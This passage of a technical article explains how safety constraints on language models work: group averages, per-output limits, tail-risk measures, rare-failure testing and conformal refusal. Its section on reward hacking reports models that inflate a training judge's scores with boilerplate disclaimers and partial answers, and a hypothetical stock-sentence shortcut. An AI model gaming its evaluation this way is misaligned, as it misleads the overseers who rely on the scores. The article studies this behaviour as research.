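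The developer then needs evidence from outside the group, such as records of how often patients take the wrong dose, or has to add slack by judgement. Allowing 15 points for a possible lean, on top of 10 for sampling, would move the model only from 40% to 55%. The wider range includes the right rate of 65%, but the guaranteed improvement falls from 0.18 nats to 0.05.

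## What a constraint on an average leaves open

The model can still fail in ways that matter even if the panel's 80% is exactly right, the detector makes no mistakes and training reaches the target. An average over all prompts is only one of four things a developer might want to control.

| Requirement on | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all prompts | E[φ] ≥ b | At least 80% of answers about medicines carry a dosage warning |
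| The average in each group of prompts | E[φ, given group g] ≥ b for every g | At least 80% do so for simple questions, and at least 80% for questions about combining drugs |
| Every output | φ(y) ≥ b for every y the model can write | No answer recommends a fatal dose |
| The rate of rare failures | P(failure) ≤ ε, with ε very small | Fewer than one answer in 100,000 recommends a fatal dose |

A failure rate is also an average, but it is so small that both measuring it and training on it become difficult.

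### Easy questions that make up for hard ones

Let 80% of the questions about medicines be easy, such as the usual dose of ibuprofen, and 20% hard, such as whether it is safe with a blood thinner. A model that warns in 95% of easy answers and 20% of hard ones has an overall rate of

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80

It meets the constraint even though four in five hard answers lack a warning.

The projection can produce this result. Suppose a base model warns in about 50% of easy answers and 1.3% of hard ones, or 40% overall. A single multiplier raises the odds of a warning about 19-fold on every question, which brings the rates to 95% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones. The average distance moved is 0.48 nats. Requiring 80% in each group takes two multipliers (in log-odds, 1.4 for easy questions and 5.7 for hard ones) and increases the distance to 0.75 nats.

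If the developer sells the model to hospitals and half the questions become hard, the overall rate with the single multiplier drops to 57.5%. Group constraints prevent this, because if every group is at 80%, any mix of them is too. They don't protect questions that belong to none of the groups.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) gives a medical example. Its models output a set of possible results for each person, and a calibration step ensures that the set contains the right one for about 90% of people overall. The set contained the right result for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those aged 60 or older, the group in which heart disease is most common. Calibrating each group separately brought all of them to 90%, but it also raised the share of the oldest group referred to a clinician from 59% to 71% and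 gave 9.5% of the youngest group an empty set.

Group constraints also require more from the annotators. A sample of 200 checked answers estimates one rate to within about 10 percentage points, so estimating the rates for ten groups that precisely takes about 2,000. Annotators who know roughly how often a model should warn overall may also not know the right rate for each kind of question.

### Requiring every output to comply

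With graded scores, one very safe answer can offset an unsafe one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies a limit of zero on average cost. Dai and colleagues used this kind of limit in Safe RLHF.

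Their method, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). The average of this feature is zero only if the model never produces an unsafe answer. A requirement on every output can thus be written as a constraint on an average, because safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. Training rewards safe answers for helpfulness alone and penalizes unsafe ones, with a penalty weight that can rise but never fall.

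| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

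The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is well within the limit on average, yet nearly a quarter of its answers are unsafe. RePO's advantage on Llama may come partly from stronger pressure overall, since it also lowers the average cost much further. The Alpaca comparison is fairer because the average costs are close, and RePO still cuts the unsafe share from 9.4% to 3.9% without lowering the helpfulness score. But Peng and colleagues cap the penalty weight, so the method doesn't guarantee that every output is safe. GPT-4 rated a much larger share of answers unsafe, on a largely different set of questions.

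An annotator's random mistakes no longer cancel out when a constraint applies to every output. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Blocking every flagged answer reduces the harmful share to 0.05%, but it also discards about 6% of all answers, more than four-fifths of them harmless.

### Limiting the worst cases

The tail, meaning the worst few per cent of outcomes, is an intermediate level between the average and the single output. If one model does 0.1 units of harm in every answer, and another does 100 units in one answer out of 1,000 and none in the rest, both average 0.1 units per answer. Over the worst 1% of answers, the first model still averages 0.1, but the second averages 10.

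This second kind of average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a harm score H and a worst share α, it equals

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(H − η, 0)] / α }

where the best η is the score at which the worst share begins. For any fixed η, max(H − η, 0) is an ordinary constraint feature, so a developer can limit the tail with the same tools as any other average. RePO's feature is the case η = 0.

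In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the base model's, and can use CVaR weights to emphasise the worst part. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with this method and, on the same data, with Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost. The share of safe answers was 55% before safety training, 93% with Safe RLHF and 97% with CVaR weights. The CVaR version scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model, and improving the tail raised its average cost above the Safe RLHF version's.

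The cost model used in training also scored those answers. On HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. Some of the milder weightings that Chittepu and colleagues tried did better on these new prompts.

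A small α suits medical advice but can make a model needlessly cautious in casual conversation. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one model that takes α as an input, so that users can choose the level of caution. A small α also wastes data, because with α at 1%, only ten of every 1,000 sampled answers count toward the tail.

Judges may also be least reliable on those ten. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared two versions of a toxicity classifier, one standing in for human raters and the other for a machine judge. The stand-in for humans gave extreme scores more often. If real raters differ from machine judges in the same way, a tail limit based on machine scores will be too lenient.

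### What testing can show about rare failures

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. A run of 3,000 answers with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise this bound to 0.16%. For n answers with no failures, the bound is about 3/n.

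This is weak evidence for a widely used model. At a million answers a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures daily, and lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million clean answers. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users ask and that the detector catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles. If users deliberately search for prompts that cause failures, testing ordinary questions gives little information about those prompts.

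Failures are also scarce in training. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 61% of batches of 500 answers contain no failures, so most updates carry no information about what to avoid.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from a small test by estimating how likely each prompt is to cause the behaviour, instead of recording whether it happened once. A prompt that looks harmless in one attempt may cause the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts. The method measures how this probability grows from the riskiest 1% of prompts to the riskiest 0.1%, and extrapolates. From 1,000 test prompts, it can forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test prompts and depend on the trend continuing beyond the data.

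### Meeting the measure but missing the purpose

A detector of dosage warnings might look for the words "do not exceed". Suppose these words appear in 40% of the base model's answers, with 36% of all answers also stating the maximum dose and 4% containing only the stock sentence "do not exceed the recommended dose". The exact projection to 80% doubles both shares, to 72% and 8%. But a network could also reach 80% by adding the stock sentence to answers that had no warning, so that 36% of answers would have a useful warning and 44% only the stock sentence. A developer who also tracked the KL divergence from the base model might notice the difference, since it is at least 0.84 nats for this shortcut and only 0.33 for the projection.

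Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in practice in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using a weighted checklist for each question. One language model checked the answers during training. A panel of three stronger models from different companies checked them against the same checklists, but only for evaluation. The training maximized the score instead of aiming for a fixed level.

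Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues counted how many of the checklist items newly credited to the model were rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrongly credited items rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A common mistake was giving credit for a two-part item when the answer covered only one part. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

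Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed that the weaker judge's scores were misleading. The model trained with that judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training score was still rising.

A stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the checklists were incomplete. In medicine, when the panel of three judges used the checklists, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel compared overall quality without the checklists, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

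About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. An answer could satisfy a safety item with a boilerplate disclaimer. This plausibly explains the decline, but the experiment didn't vary the weights to test it. Language models also made all the panel's judgements, and each setting had only one training run.

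*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests that when the stronger judge in such comparisons is imperfect, the direction in which each judge's scores move is more informative than the size of the gap between them. A constant bias in the stronger judge shifts all its scores by the same amount, so the size of the gap means little, but that bias can't make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. That pattern is a sign that the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving.

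### Controlling risk when the model answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and withhold risky answers at the time of use. Conformal methods do this with a threshold, set using a sample of checked cases to keep the error rate on similar new cases below a chosen limit α.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, use this approach to limit false claims. A second language model scores each claim in an answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true, assuming that the earlier claims are. The answer's score S(y) is the product, so claims scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.77. Answers that score below a threshold τ get zero probability, and the rest keep their relative probabilities:

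q(y) = p′(y) / Z if S(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

This is the projection onto the requirement that every answer pass the threshold, applied to each prompt separately. Some prompts may have no passing answer, so p′ is a mixture of the base model (weight 1 − β) and a refusal to answer (weight β). A refusal always passes and counts as correct. The experiments use β = 0.1.

Refusals are therefore concentrated on hard prompts. If 90% of the base model's answers to a prompt pass, the system refuses 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or 11%, of the time. If only 1% pass, it refuses 92% of the time.

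If the scores were perfectly calibrated probabilities, setting τ to 1 − α would be enough. Because they aren't, Emmenegger and colleagues choose τ from data:

1. For each of n prompts, sample M answers, score them and label each one for false claims.
2. For every τ, compute the prompt's error rate, h(τ) = (1 − β)(share that pass and are wrong) / (β + (1 − β)(share that pass)).
3. Replace h(τ) with its highest value at τ or any stricter threshold. This is needed because a stricter threshold can remove a correct answer, leave a wrong one and so raise the error rate.
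4. Add up these values over the n prompts, add 1 in case the new prompt goes as badly as possible, and divide by n + 1. Choose the lowest τ for which the result is at most α.

The method guarantees that, on average over prompts and calibration samples, at most a share α of responses contains a false claim. This assumes that the new prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, which holds if they are all random draws from the same source. The scores don't have to be accurate, since poor scores lead to more refusals rather than more errors. The guarantee holds exactly if the system picks its response from M fresh samples plus the refusal. If the system samples from the model's full distribution instead, the guarantee holds only in the limit as M grows.

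The guarantee depends on the labels. GPT-5.4 supplied them in the experiments, so any false claim it accepted counted as true. Like the 80% warning rate, the guarantee is an average over prompts, so it may not hold for a particular group of them.

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, using 20 answers per prompt. Measured accuracy met every target. They compared the method with an earlier one by Mohri and Hashimoto, which deletes doubtful claims from finished answers. In mathematics, deletion left many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. The new method sometimes refused to answer, but the solutions it gave were more often complete at higher targets. For biographies, an AI judge found the new method's answers more complete and helpful, but preferred the edited biographies when refusals were counted.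 The new method's biographies were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim, because part of its measured accuracy came from refusals.

Other conformal methods extend the guarantee to groups. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) does this for false claims, and combines scores from several language models to keep more of the true ones. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of group guarantees on multiple-choice science questions. Their system declines to answer when the model is too uncertain, and is meant to get at most 10% of the answers it gives wrong. When the mix of easy and hard questions shifted, errors exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials with a single threshold.

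They then set separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. In 500 trials without a shift, Qwen3-4B never exceeded the limit, compared with 11% of trials under a single threshold. But the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 48%. Each group also needs its own checked examples. Even if the model makes no errors, a developer needs 29 examples to show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10%, and 44 per group to show this for five groups at once. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, Qwen3-4B declined every question, and Llama-3.1-8B still exceeded the limit by 1.4 points in its worst group.
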